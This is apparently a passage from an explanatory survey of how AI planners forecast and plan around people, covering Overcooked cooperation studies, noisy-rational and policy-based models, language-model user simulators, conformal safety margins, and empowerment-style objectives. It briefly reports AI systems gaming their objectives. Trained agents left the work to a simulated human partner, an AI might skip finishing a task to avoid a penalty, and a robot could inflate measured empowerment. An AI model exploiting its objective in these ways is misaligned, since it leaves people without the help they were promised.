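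In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches again and found that human data worked better, especially in more complex kitchens. They also proposed a way to make better use of either source, by forecasting a partner's actions from a variable, z, as well as from the state of the game.

The variable z is a list of numbers that encodes a partner's style, skill or intentions. A neural network learns to compress each recorded game into a value of z and to predict the player's actions from it. Designers can then generate new partners by choosing other values of z, including ones between those of recorded players. If they have only a few human games, they can choose values close to those games' values. In tests with people, AIs trained with these generated partners consistently did better than those trained by earlier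 methods, whether the original games came from people or from AIs.

Artificial partners are unlikely to show behaviour that doesn't serve the score. *Overcooked* can include tomatoes as well as onions, and *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many extra moves. AIs that train only for points therefore all make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions might fetch only tomatoes, and an AI that has trained with onion cooks can spoil their soup. Strouse and colleagues also warned that their method may produce poor partners if the game's reward doesn't match how people approach the task.

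The AI also has to know more than one convention. In the ring kitchen, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that the convention learned by pure self-play worked well in only half of the situations where conventions mattered. An AI trained on several conventions was the only one that scored higher with people than an expert human partner did (p = 0.045).

Some AIs still fail with partners who do only part of the job. In *PopGen* (2026), one simulated partner fills the pot but never starts it cooking. A self-play AI paired with this partner fetched a dish about 22 times per game but never served soup. An AI trained by fictitious co-play served none either. POPPLAY, the paper's proposed method, served only 0.72 soups per game, but it was much better at filling other gaps. When the partner only plated and served, POPPLAY put about five onions per game in the pot, while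 the self-play AI put in none.

### Unfamiliar kitchens as well as unfamiliar partners

Most of these AIs trained in the same kitchens where researchers later tested them, but a household robot will have to work in homes it has never seen. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training one AI across many kitchens might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. In 2025, researchers tried this with self-play and found that it improved cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

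In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners. They first trained several AIs by self-play across randomly generated kitchens. They then trained a new AI to play with these AIs, including early and half-trained versions of them, in many different kitchens. The new AI also had to predict the next state of the game. Doing this well required anticipating its partner's actions, so it learned a model of its partner's behaviour without anyone designing one.

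Zhang and colleagues tested their AI with 73 people in two kitchens where it had never trained. It scored significantly higher than all five rivals, although four of them had trained in those kitchens. The participants also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. When the researchers removed the prediction task, the AI did worse with unfamiliar AI partners.

Training across many kitchens wasn't enough by itself. In a simpler game where two players had to meet, the 2025 method scored about half as much as the new method when both the partner and the meeting places were unfamiliar.

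The AI predicted people's movements better than chance, and its estimate of their skill loosely matched the experience they reported. It also used such estimates to decide where to put an onion. With a skilled AI partner, it chose the nearest pot and expected the partner to add the next onion. With an unskilled partner, it chose another pot so that at least one soup would start cooking. But Zhang and colleagues found that it had learned about broad levels of skill, not a particular partner's intentions.

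The *Overcooked* results support training with varied partners more clearly than they support collecting human data. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their AI with one trained on human play, so their success doesn't show whether human data would have helped. Many of these methods also produce no explicit forecast of what people will do, which limits their use outside training. A planner with an impact penalty, for example, couldn't use them to work out what a family would have done without the robot.

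### Adding habits to the noisy-rational model

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, try to fix the noisy-rational model instead of replacing it. They object that it treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones. Suppose a woman can walk to work by route A, B or C, and B is the shortest. She takes route A four days in a row. If the planner knows that she wants to get to work quickly, the noisy-rational model still forecasts route B for the fifth day, just as confidently as before, because it ignores her past choices given her current location.

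Laidlaw and Dragan apply the same exponential formula to whole policies instead of individual courses of action:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of the policy)

Her policy includes what she tends to do at every junction. The planner assumes that she follows one policy throughout, and updates its belief about which one as it watches her:

P(next action | past actions) = Σ P(next action | policy, state) × P(policy | past actions)

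With a continuous range of policies, the sum becomes an integral.

For a simple example, suppose the woman has a usual route, which she takes on 90% of days, and takes each of the others on 5%. Before seeing her, the planner gives a 70% chance that her usual route is B, 25% that it is A and 5% that it is C. The noisy-rational model in this table starts with the same forecast:

| Days on route A so far | Noisy-rational forecast for A | Policy-based forecast for A |
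|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 26% | 78% |
| 2 | 26% | 89% |
| 4 | 26% | 90% |

A designer could instead let the planner conclude that she prefers route A, perhaps for the view. But Laidlaw and Dragan point out that if the model of her preferences is flexible enough to explain any behaviour, it becomes equivalent to imitation learning. It then loses the noisy-rational model's main advantage, which is working with very little data.

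A computer can't list every policy in a game like *Overcooked*. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore trained a neural network that takes the state of the game and a random list of 1,000 numbers, and returns a probability for each action. Each list of numbers produces a different policy. The training rewards the network for producing policies that score well and vary widely. Laidlaw and Dragan then simulated games with 50,000 of these policies and trained a second network to predict each player's next action from that player's earlier ones.

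They tested the method on human games that Carroll and colleagues had recorded in three of the kitchens. The noisy-rational model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which was trained on other people's games in the same kitchens. The only human data the new model used was the earlier part of the game it was predicting, and each game lasted about three minutes.

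The comparison with random guessing is a little misleading, because people stood still most of the time. Laidlaw and Dragan found that a model with no information about the aim of the game could look almost as good as behaviour cloning by predicting that people would stay put. When they excluded the actions where people stood still, that model did badly. The noisy-rational model improved but was still worse than behaviour cloning and the policy-based model.

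The results support the claim that people err in patterned ways. They give less support to the claim that designers need more data, because the improvement came from a better assumption about people. The method still assumes that people are close to optimal, and it requires knowledge of what they want. A model that assumes people want the highest score could make poor predictions about somebody who insists on tomato soup.

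### Language models as models of people

Language models might supply the missing knowledge about people, since they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The most ambitious attempt is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained a language model on Psych-101, a large collection of human results from psychology experiments. They present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, and say it can predict and simulate human behaviour in any domain.

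Critics dispute what Centaur's accuracy shows. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it doesn't specify a mechanism by which people think. It could fit any behavioural data, including data that didn't come from humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that researchers judging whether a system is humanlike should examine how it produces its answers as well as whether they match people's. It also argues that running on a neural network doesn't make Centaur humanlike, since these networks differ from the brain in fundamental ways.

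These are objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, and a planner doesn't need such a theory if its forecasts are right. But how the model produces those forecasts can affect whether they stay right. Suppose people in an experiment prefer the safer of two bets, which always appears on the left. A model that has learned "people choose the left" predicts their choices as well as one that has learned "people choose the safer bet", but the first model fails once the safer bet appears on the right. A planner creates new situations when it tries new actions, so it needs to know which rule its model has learned.

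A language model can also understand someone's state of mind and still wrongly predict what they will do. *SimpleToM* (2024) tests this with short stories in which one person lacks some information. For example, a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. A model might correctly answer that she doesn't know the milk is sour, then predict that she will put it back. *SimpleToM* found a "jarring gap" in the leading models of the time between inferring what people know and predicting their behavior, and planning depends mostly on predicting behavior.

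That finding is two years old, and the 2026 tests of persuasion without conversation suggest that newer models may do better. But the small language models in the ROTE experiments were still poor at predicting someone's next action directly.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Developers already use language models to stand in for people when they test AI agents. In τ-bench, for example, an agent handles requests from simulated customers, including shoppers. Such tests are a useful check on how well language models simulate human behaviour, because researchers can give the same tasks to real people.

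*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the real ones and more similar to one another. They gave more information at the start and complained less when the conversation went wrong. Many also rated the agents higher than people did. The paper still recommends simulated users for quick, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between agents, but says claims about real users need separate tests with people.

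Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, similarly compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. An agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Success rates measured with simulated customers were too low on hard tasks and too high on moderately difficult ones, so a developer couldn't correct them by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

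A planner that used these models to predict what people will do would probably make the same errors. It would overestimate how readily people volunteer what they know and underestimate how much they object. That could be harmful for an AI that relies on objections to find out when it has made a mistake.

### What better forecasts are worth to a planner

A model can be accurate about people on average but no better than chance at predicting what any one of them will do. Suppose half the players in the ring kitchen always go clockwise and the other half always go anticlockwise. A model that forecasts a 50% chance of each direction is right about the group. But an AI that uses it to guess which way its partner will go on each of ten laps will be right only five times on average. An AI that assumes each person keeps to one direction, and remembers the first lap, will be right 9.5 times on average.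 More data about other players wouldn't improve the first model's guesses about the partner.

This favours models that adapt to the individual person, such as those proposed by Laidlaw and Dragan and by Liang and colleagues. It gives less support to models that simulate people as all alike. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained falls in between, since it adapts to a partner's skill but not to their particular intentions.

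Learned models have a mixed record in new situations. Laidlaw and Dragan note that a policy learned by imitation in one environment may not work in another. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, AIs that had each trained in only one kitchen failed in 100 new ones. Training across many kitchens solved much of this problem, but every kitchen still had the same rules and goal. A robot in a real home would also meet tasks its designers hadn't included in training.

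More accurate forecasts don't always improve the plan. In simulations with a cloned human partner, Laidlaw and Dragan found that AIs trained with their policy-based model consistently did better than those trained with the noisy-rational model. They expected the AIs to do better still if they could remember what their partner had done, because that memory made the forecasts accurate. But it made little difference to the AIs' performance, and they suggest this may be because AIs with memory are difficult to train. They didn't test any of these AIs with real people.

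A planner can also exploit its model in ways its designers didn't intend. When Carroll and colleagues trained AIs with a competent human model from the start, most of the AIs never learned to play well and left the work to the simulated person. The researchers had to begin with self-play and introduce the human model gradually.

They also tried a planner that used a cloned human model to search for the best sequence of actions. It worked well in simulation when the model was an exact copy of its partner. They then gave it a model trained on one half of the human data from the same kitchen and paired it with a partner trained on the other half. The two often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored few or no points. Both always chose their most likely or highest-scoring action, so neither took a random action that might have broken the loop. The AI trained by trial and error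 with a cloned model from the same half of the data as the planner's did much better, even though its forecasts of the partner were also imperfect.

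## The case for planning around the forecast's errors

A richer behaviour model will still make mistakes, because people walk round spills the robot can't see, change their minds, and want things no designer thought to list. The third camp therefore plans for the forecast to fail. Its planners compare each forecast with what the person does, and try to leave enough room to avoid a collision when the forecast is wrong.

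### Confidence in the model

In the noisy-rational model, a high β usually means that the person rarely makes mistakes. Fisac and colleagues instead treat β as the planner's confidence in its own model. A woman who walks around spilt coffee is acting sensibly, but she looks irrational to a robot whose model doesn't include the spill. If the planner treats β as unknown and lowers it when her steps don't fit the model, the forecast spreads over more possible paths and the robot gives her more space, without needing to detect the spill.

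The update works in the same way as the one for hidden goals:

new belief(β) ∝ P(observed step | β) × old belief(β)

The planner then averages its forecast over the values of β, weighted by that belief.

The woman is again four metres from the kettle, with the same three possible steps. The planner considers only β = 0, where she moves at random, and β = 5, where she almost always takes the direct route. It gives each a starting probability of 50%. She takes two steps towards the kettle and then one sideways.

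| Steps seen so far | Belief in β = 5 | Forecast that her next step is towards the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 66% |
| 1 towards | 75% | 83% |
| 2 towards | 90% | 93% |
| 2 towards, 1 sideways | 5% | 37% |

One sideways step outweighs the two earlier steps because its probability is about 0.2% if β = 5 and 33% if β = 0. A planner with β fixed at 5 would still assign a probability of more than 99% to a step towards the kettle.

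Fisac and colleagues use about ten values of β instead of two. Between observations they let the belief drift slowly back towards equal odds for each value, so that old steps count for less and the robot can regain confidence once she is past the spill. The planner can learn her speed or destination at the same time. They think the robot would still need the confidence estimate, because limited sensors and scarce data restrict how far it can refine its model on the spot without overfitting.

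### The drone and its safety certificate

To test this, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three set-ups. In the first, people walked straight to a goal included in the robot's model. In the second, they had to avoid a coffee spill that wasn't in the model. In the third, they visited two goals from the model and then returned to the start, which the model didn't list as a goal. The researchers replayed each walk in a simulation where a small drone had to cross the same space, with β fixed at 0.05, fixed at 10, or inferred.

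On the straight walks, all three versions did about equally well. With the spill, the drone that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance, while both fixed versions came closer to the person and took longer. With the unlisted goal, the three kept similar distances, but the drone that inferred β was several seconds faster. It's a little surprising that a fixed low confidence, which sounds like the cautious choice, wasn't safer around the spill. The people in the recordings couldn't react to the simulated drone, though Fisac and colleagues also flew a real one around a person.

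The drone's safety certificate has two parts. The first is a worst-case bound on flying errors, which a method called FaSTrack calculates in advance. This bound is a box around the planned position that the drone won't leave as long as wind and other disturbances stay within set limits. The second part uses the forecast to calculate the probability that the person will be close enough to collide with a drone anywhere in that box. The planner rejects any point on the path where this probability exceeds 1%.

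The certificate assumes that the forecast probabilities are accurate and that the person doesn't react to the drone. Fisac and colleagues consider the second assumption plausible for a very small robot, and point out that a person who does step aside will usually make a collision less likely.

Another weakness is that the 1% limit applies to each moment, not to the whole path. Calculating a path's exact risk in flight takes too long, so the planner uses the risk at the most dangerous moment as an estimate. A path with 20 moments at 0.9% each would pass, although its total risk could be from 0.9% to 18%. Fisac and colleagues accept that this estimate is optimistic and rely on the drone to re-plan as the danger becomes clearer. But their drone flies at up to 0.25 metres per second and the person walks at about 1 metre per second, so the drone has to start moving early.

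### When nothing on the list fits

Treating β as unknown also helps with the letterbox example, where the planner believed that the person had to be heading for one of two doors. Suppose the planner also considers the possibility that neither door explains her movements, in which case she is equally likely to step left or right. It gives this possibility a prior of 50% and each door 25%.

| Steps seen so far | Left door | Right door | Neither |
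|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 left | 76% | under 1% | 23% |
| 4 left, 2 right | 34% | 2% | 64% |
| 4 left, 4 right | 7% | 7% | 86% |

Two steps after she turns back, the new planner already rates its list as probably incomplete, while the original planner still gives the left door a 94% probability. But the new planner also favours the left door while she is walking to the letterbox, because that walk looks the same as a walk to the left door.

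In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) found the same strength and weakness in a robot arm. The arm had to carry a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. Twelve people guided it by hand to show it how. The robot estimated β along with how much they cared about three things: moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table, and keeping it away from the laptop. If β was low for every combination of the three, no combination explained the demonstrations well, and the robot could stop and ask.

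When the participants were told to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right explanation. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which wasn't one of the three things, the robot's confidence was low throughout. But when they changed position, some of the paths that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that they cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as robots consider more explanations, since one of them is more likely to fit by accident. Only more varied demonstrations can rule out an accidental fit.

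In a second study, another 12 people corrected the arm by pushing it while it worked, and the robot estimated β from how efficient each push was. Someone who wants the cup lower will push straight down, so a mostly sideways push that happens to lower it probably has another purpose. When people corrected the cup's height or angle and the robot's model didn't include that feature, estimating β brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to what they wanted (p = 0.001). Estimating β made no significant difference when the model did include the feature.

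Participants reported less unintended learning, but they didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task. This makes sense, because ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson but doesn't teach it the right one. Ignoring a push could also be dangerous if it was a warning, so stopping to ask seems safer when there is time.

### Worst-case reachable sets

A planner can avoid probabilities by calculating everywhere a person could be. If she moves no faster than 2 metres per second, she will be within 2 metres of her current position one second from now. These positions form her reachable set. A robot that stays out of it can't hit her, whatever she intends and however she reacts to the robot. The guarantee fails if she exceeds the assumed speed or the robot misjudges where she is.

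The disadvantage is that the set is large. After 4.8 seconds, it is a circle with a radius of 9.6 metres, which is bigger than most living rooms.

Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, shrink the reachable set by including only actions that are plausible under a forecast, then widen it when confidence in the forecast falls. Their forecasts come from Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts how other drivers will steer and accelerate. Recalculating a reachable set is normally too slow to do while driving, so they train a second network in advance to supply the set for any level of confidence. A collision check then takes about 4 milliseconds.

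They tried this on two unusual scenes from recorded traffic. In one, a driver makes a U-turn from the rightmost lane as the planner's car approaches at 21 metres per second. With the confidence estimate, the car detects the danger 52 metres before the stop line and brakes comfortably. Without it, the car detects the danger only 10 metres before the line and crashes, because it needs 22 metres to stop even at full braking. In the other scene, a driver runs a stop sign. The car detects the danger at 48 metres with the estimate and at 6 metres without it, and again crashes only without it.

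These scenes illustrate the method more than they test it, because Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lowest confidence level by hand to work in both. The sets also fall far short of covering the worst case. At full confidence, they cover only the central 7.5% of the forecast's probability for steering, and likewise for acceleration. At the lowest confidence, they cover actions that had about a 41% probability in the original forecast. The sets are larger than these percentages suggest because the calculation allows the driver to keep choosing the most extreme action in the range, but a driver who acts outside that range can still leave the set.

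### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction sets a safety margin from the forecast's past mistakes. Suppose a robot has forecast where 99 people would be in one second and recorded how far off each forecast was. The designer will accept a 10% chance that the next forecast misses by more than the margin. The rule is to sort the recorded errors and use the pth smallest, where

p = (number of records + 1) × (1 − accepted chance of a miss), rounded up

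Here p is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.6 metres, the robot allows for the next person being up to 0.6 metres from the forecast position, and this margin will be enough with at least 90% probability.

The guarantee holds for any forecasting model, because a bad model gets a wide margin. But it requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning the new case is as likely as any recorded one to have the largest error, the second largest, and so on. The 90% is also an average across everyone, so if a tenth of the people are running, the margin could be wide enough for 95% of the walkers but only 45% of the runners.

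*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses these margins in model-predictive control. To cover a whole trip, the method divides the accepted chance of a miss by the number of steps. With 12 steps and a total of 10%, each step gets 0.83%. The margin would then have to be the 100th smallest error, but there are only 99 records, so it becomes infinite. With 119 records, the margin is the largest recorded error. If the planner can find a path that respects every margin, the whole trip has at least a 90% chance of being free of collisions.

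The margins can still be much smaller than worst-case sets. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026), conformal sets for the positions of people's joints had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than sets based on ISO 13855, an industrial safety standard, which assumed people move at up to 2 metres per second. The comparison left out test data in which people moved faster than this limit, so it doesn't show how either method performs when the speed assumption fails.

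### When the robot's actions make the records out of date

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's actions don't affect how other people move. They think this is approximately true of a self-driving car that drives conservatively. But records of pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car are weak evidence of what they will do when the car accelerates. If a new margin changes the robot's path, people may respond differently, and the old forecast errors may no longer represent the new ones.

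Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this "endogenous distribution shift" and measure it with simulated vehicles. They compare a margin calculated once with one they recalculate each time the vehicle's behaviour changes. A miss means a vehicle was outside its margin. Success means reaching the goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Margin | Misses, two vehicles (target 15%) | Success, two vehicles | Misses, three vehicles (target 10%) | Success, three vehicles |
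|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 57% | n/a | 24.5% |
| Calculated once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalculated | 12.35% | 96.5% | 11.03% | 87.5% |
| Recalculated, with the forecasting model retrained | 4.1% | 97% | 7.1% | 97% |

The margin calculated only once was too wide with two vehicles, causing deadlocks, and much too narrow with three, so a designer couldn't have corrected it by always adding a bit more. Recalculating the margin brought the misses close to the target, and also retraining the forecasting model worked best. But when Binny and Dixit kept recalculating with three vehicles without retraining, the margins began to change again. Their guarantee applies only once the margins have settled, so it doesn't protect anyone during the earlier rounds.

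Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, try to keep every round safe by adding an allowance for people's reactions:

new margin = margin needed under the old plan + largest shift in behaviour that the new plan could cause

Suppose a car has been keeping a margin of 2 metres, and its records show that 0.8 metres would have been enough. If each metre cut from the margin could shift the pedestrian's path by up to half a metre, the new margin should be 1.2 metres. Cutting the margin from 2 metres to 1.2 could shift the path by up to 0.4 metres, so the car needs that 0.4 in addition to the 0.8 from its records. The car drives with the new margin, collects new records and repeats the calculation.

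They tested it on a simulated pedestrian who moves away from the car, using a forecast that deliberately left out this reaction. Their margin settled at about 0.78 metres and contained the pedestrian's path at least 90% of the time, as intended. A margin based on old records was about 0.54 metres and almost never contained the path. A pedestrian who moves away from the car can leave the predicted area safely, so leaving it did not necessarily mean a collision. In a second test, with drones that had all learned to avoid collisions, even the methods without the allowance had no collisions.

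The guarantee requires a safe starting margin and a limit on how strongly people can react to a change in the plan. That limit is hard to justify for real pedestrians. Someone deciding whether to cross may go if the car is slightly slower and wait if it is slightly faster, so a tiny change in the plan can change where they end up by several metres. The method also needs fresh records for every new plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used 1,000 runs per round in the pedestrian case, which is easy to do in a simulation but would take a long time on a street.

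Other papers deal with the same problem differently. *When Environments Shift* (2026) designs margins to withstand changes in traffic, social norms and how agents affect each other. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) builds on methods that reweight old records according to how the situation has changed, though the quantities involved are hard to calculate in complex settings. It too assumes that the designer has a safe policy to start from. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that updating the margins may invalidate the guarantee, and adds an allowance for the shift that the update causes.

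### The freezing robot

Wide margins can leave a robot with nowhere to go. Trautman and Krause raised this objection, known as the freezing robot problem, in 2010. Suppose a person half a metre wide is walking down the middle of a corridor three metres wide, leaving 1.25 metres on each side. A robot half a metre wide can get past if its margin is 0.75 metres or less. At 0.8 metres, neither side is wide enough, so the robot stops, much as a robot with a very strong impact penalty does nothing.

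A robot that freezes isn't necessarily safe. In a test in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024), a benchmark planner rated its target safe to reach at the start, then unsafe two steps later. Such a reversal may only be annoying in a corridor, but it endangers a car halfway across a junction. The paper proposes a planner that keeps a safe route to the target available throughout.

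Lindemann and colleagues point out that planning over shorter periods also helps, because the margins grow with the length of the forecast. But it can't help if the corridor is too narrow to fit even the margin for a short forecast.

Another reply is that people make room. If the person in the corridor moves half a metre to one side when she sees the robot, the gap on the other side grows to 1.75 metres and the robot can pass. A planner that assumes she will ignore the robot can't account for this. The deadlocks that Binny and Dixit observed show the harm in that mistake, since the vehicle got through more often once its margin reflected how the other vehicle behaved around it.

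This reply is a convincing criticism of planners that ignore people's reactions. But it makes the robot's progress depend on another forecast, that people will move, and how reliably they move for machines is a separate empirical question. A sensible compromise would be for the robot to edge forward and pass only once the person has made room.

### Using these tools with an impact penalty

Researchers developed the methods above mainly to prevent collisions and misunderstood instructions, and none of the experiments described here combines them with an impact penalty. Overman and Bayati's adjustable penalty relies on overseers' scores rather than forecasts of what people would have done, so it isn't an example of this combination.

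Combining them would be harder than it sounds, because uncertainty can weaken an impact penalty. Suppose a robot is 99% sure that a woman will keep her vase, and its penalty is the fall in the probability that the vase survives. The penalty for smashing the vase is then 0.99. If she starts behaving oddly and the robot's confidence falls to 50%, the penalty is only 0.5. The same low confidence that makes a drone keep further away from people would make this robot less careful with their belongings.

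The designer could instead base the penalty on the highest plausible chance that the vase would have survived. This protects the vase when the planner is unsure, but it encourages the planner to interfere if she does want to throw the vase away.

Conformal prediction needs a record of past errors, and a working robot can't collect one for its do-nothing baseline. A designer could leave the robot idle on randomly chosen days and record its forecast errors. The resulting margin would apply to an average day in the same household if the household's habits stayed the same and the robot's work on one day didn't affect what people did on the next.

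## The case for objectives that need less prediction

The fourth camp would change an AI's objective so that less depends on forecasting exactly what people will do. They think an AI should protect what people are able to do, or ask them what they want. For example, a robot that leaves a woman's pans clean and within reach is ready whether she cooks at six, at eight or not at all.

### Counting other people's future rewards

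In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) give an AI a share of the reward that others can expect after it has finished its task. They describe the others by value functions. A value function V gives the total reward that someone can expect to collect from each state onwards. The AI has a list of possible value functions and a probability P(V) for each. It gets only its own task reward until its last step, when it receives:

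final reward = α₁ × r₁(s, a, s′) + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Here r₁ is the task reward, s′ is the state in which the AI finishes, and γ is the discount factor. The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". If α₂ is 0, the AI ignores everyone else.

The other agents follow fixed policies and act only after the AI has finished. The AI therefore doesn't have to predict what they would have done while it was working, which is the hardest forecast that an impact penalty requires.

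Alamdari and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen where the AI loses 1 point for every step. They compared it with an AI whose objective includes its own ability to do future tasks. This second AI uses a simplified version of the future-task method, without the do-nothing baseline. The table shows how many extra steps the AI took, and then the effect on the next cook.

| What the next cook needs | Ordinary AI | AI that considers its own future tasks | Considerate AI |
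|---|---|---|---|
| A closed fridge, so the food keeps | 0, cook can't finish | 1, no effect | 1, no effect |
| A kitchen free of peanut traces | 0, cook can't finish | 1, cook can't finish | 2, no effect |
| Salt on a shelf she can reach easily | 0, cook can't finish | 1, one extra step | 1, no effect |
| A hot oven | 0, no effect | 1, two steps saved | 1, two steps saved |

The considerate AI handled the peanuts better because it took the next cook's allergy into account, while the other AI cleaned the kitchen only well enough for itself. But Alamdari and colleagues gave the considerate AI the right value function, so their test shows how useful it is to know about the allergy without showing how a robot would find out about it.

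Caring more about other agents doesn't always lead to better results. In another test, two agents needed the same key to make a box. With α₂ at 0, the first agent left with the key and the second couldn't make anything. With a small α₂, the first agent returned the key and lost little reward. With a large α₂, it also carried materials for the second agent, and lost so much reward that the two agents' average reward fell.

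A simpler version of the objective depends only on whether others can start their tasks. In this test, five agents may later need a key to collect a package, and the AI can leave it in one of three places. Two agents have access to the nearest place, four to the next and all five to the furthest. The AI chose the nearest with α₂ = 1, the next with α₂ = 5 and the furthest with α₂ = 25. When the fifth agent gains access, the share of agents able to start rises from 80% to 100%. Ignoring discounting, this increase is worth one extra step to the AI when α₂ is 5 and five extra steps when α₂ is 25.

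This version removes a lot of prediction, because the AI doesn't need to know when the agents will come or what they will do with the packages. The version with value functions removes less, because a value function summarises a forecast of what someone wants and how well she will pursue it, which somebody still has to make. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate value functions could lead the AI to do harm. They also note that people's rewards may be on very different scales, and that an AI might avoid finishing its task to escape a penalty for what happens afterwards.

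The AI again has to forecast others' behaviour when everyone acts at once. For that case, an earlier version of *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives the AI a share of others' expected reward at every step. The others still follow fixed policies, so they never change their habits because of the AI. A 2024 restatement, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, suggests that a robot chef should leave some milk if others might need it later, which requires the robot to estimate how much they will want.

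### Imagining the AI in the other's place

An AI could avoid learning other people's value functions by using its own. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, have the AI imagine that it has swapped places with another agent. It estimates how much reward it could expect in that position and combines this with its own prospects:

value of an action = β × value for itself + (1 − β) × value if it were in the other's place

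The weight β is the AI's selfishness, and has nothing to do with the β of the noisy-rational model.

In one gridworld, a robot shares a room with a cat, and either can injure the other by bumping into it. The more selfish robots injured the cat more often, which also removed the only danger to themselves. The less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without hurting the cat. In a second gridworld, a robot and a person collect batteries, and each extra battery is worth less to whoever takes it. The robot's and the person's rewards were most equal when β was 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the person.

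This method assumes that the cat wants what the robot wants, so it doesn't need to predict the cat's preferences. That assumption is reasonable for injuries but not for much else. As Bussmann and colleagues point out, a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, which would harm a cat. The AI's estimate also assumes that the other agent would act as skilfully as the AI in the same position. The robot would have the same trouble with the peanuts as the AI that considered only its own future tasks. Bussmann and colleagues built the position swap by hand and gave the robot the cat's location even when the cat was out of its sight.

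### Preserving a person's options

Empowerment measures how much control a person has over what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between her actions and the state they lead to, or how much her actions could reveal about the outcome. If nothing happens by chance, it is the logarithm of the number of states she can reach. Someone who can reach eight states has an empowerment of 3 bits, and if a robot blocks four of them, this falls to 2 bits.

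*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) adds a person's empowerment to an assistant's reward so that the assistant can help her without guessing her goal. In one example, a robot controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person to fit through, and door D leads to the same place as door C. Opening B and C increases her empowerment, but opening A and D as well does not increase it further.

They compared this approach with goal inference in a gridworld where the assistant can move heavy blocks that trap a simulated person. Each figure is the share of 100 trials in which the person reached her goal. The number in brackets is the average number of steps in successful trials.

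| Assistant's method | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two possible goals including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two possible goals, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a possible goal | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference failed when the assistant moved a block onto the person's real goal. She then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so the assistant never moved it away. The empowering assistant had no list of goals to get wrong, but it was slower than an assistant with a short, correct list.

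Du and colleagues also tested a simplified measure, based on how widely possible outcomes vary, in an assistant that helped people land a simulated spacecraft. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and people's landings succeeded significantly more often.

Empowerment replaces a forecast of what a person will do with a model of what she can do. Such a model is usually easier to build, but it can still be wrong. A robot that assumes everyone can climb stairs will overestimate the options of someone in a wheelchair. Alamdari and colleagues add that the measure may count control over things nobody wants to control. For example, a robot could raise a person's measured empowerment by installing a hundred light switches.

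*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) adapts a theorem that connects an agent's empowerment with its average reward over many goals. One of the theorem's assumptions is that the agent is noisily rational.

Some applications of these objectives still need almost as much prediction. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains an assistant to write the predictable parts of a text or program and leave the important decisions to the person. During training, a language model estimates how likely each continuation is, and the method picks the longest one whose total probability stays above a threshold. If each word has a 90% chance of being right and the threshold is 50%, the assistant writes six words. It needs a good forecast of the person's next words, even though it doesn't need to know her goal.

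### Bystanders who lose their options

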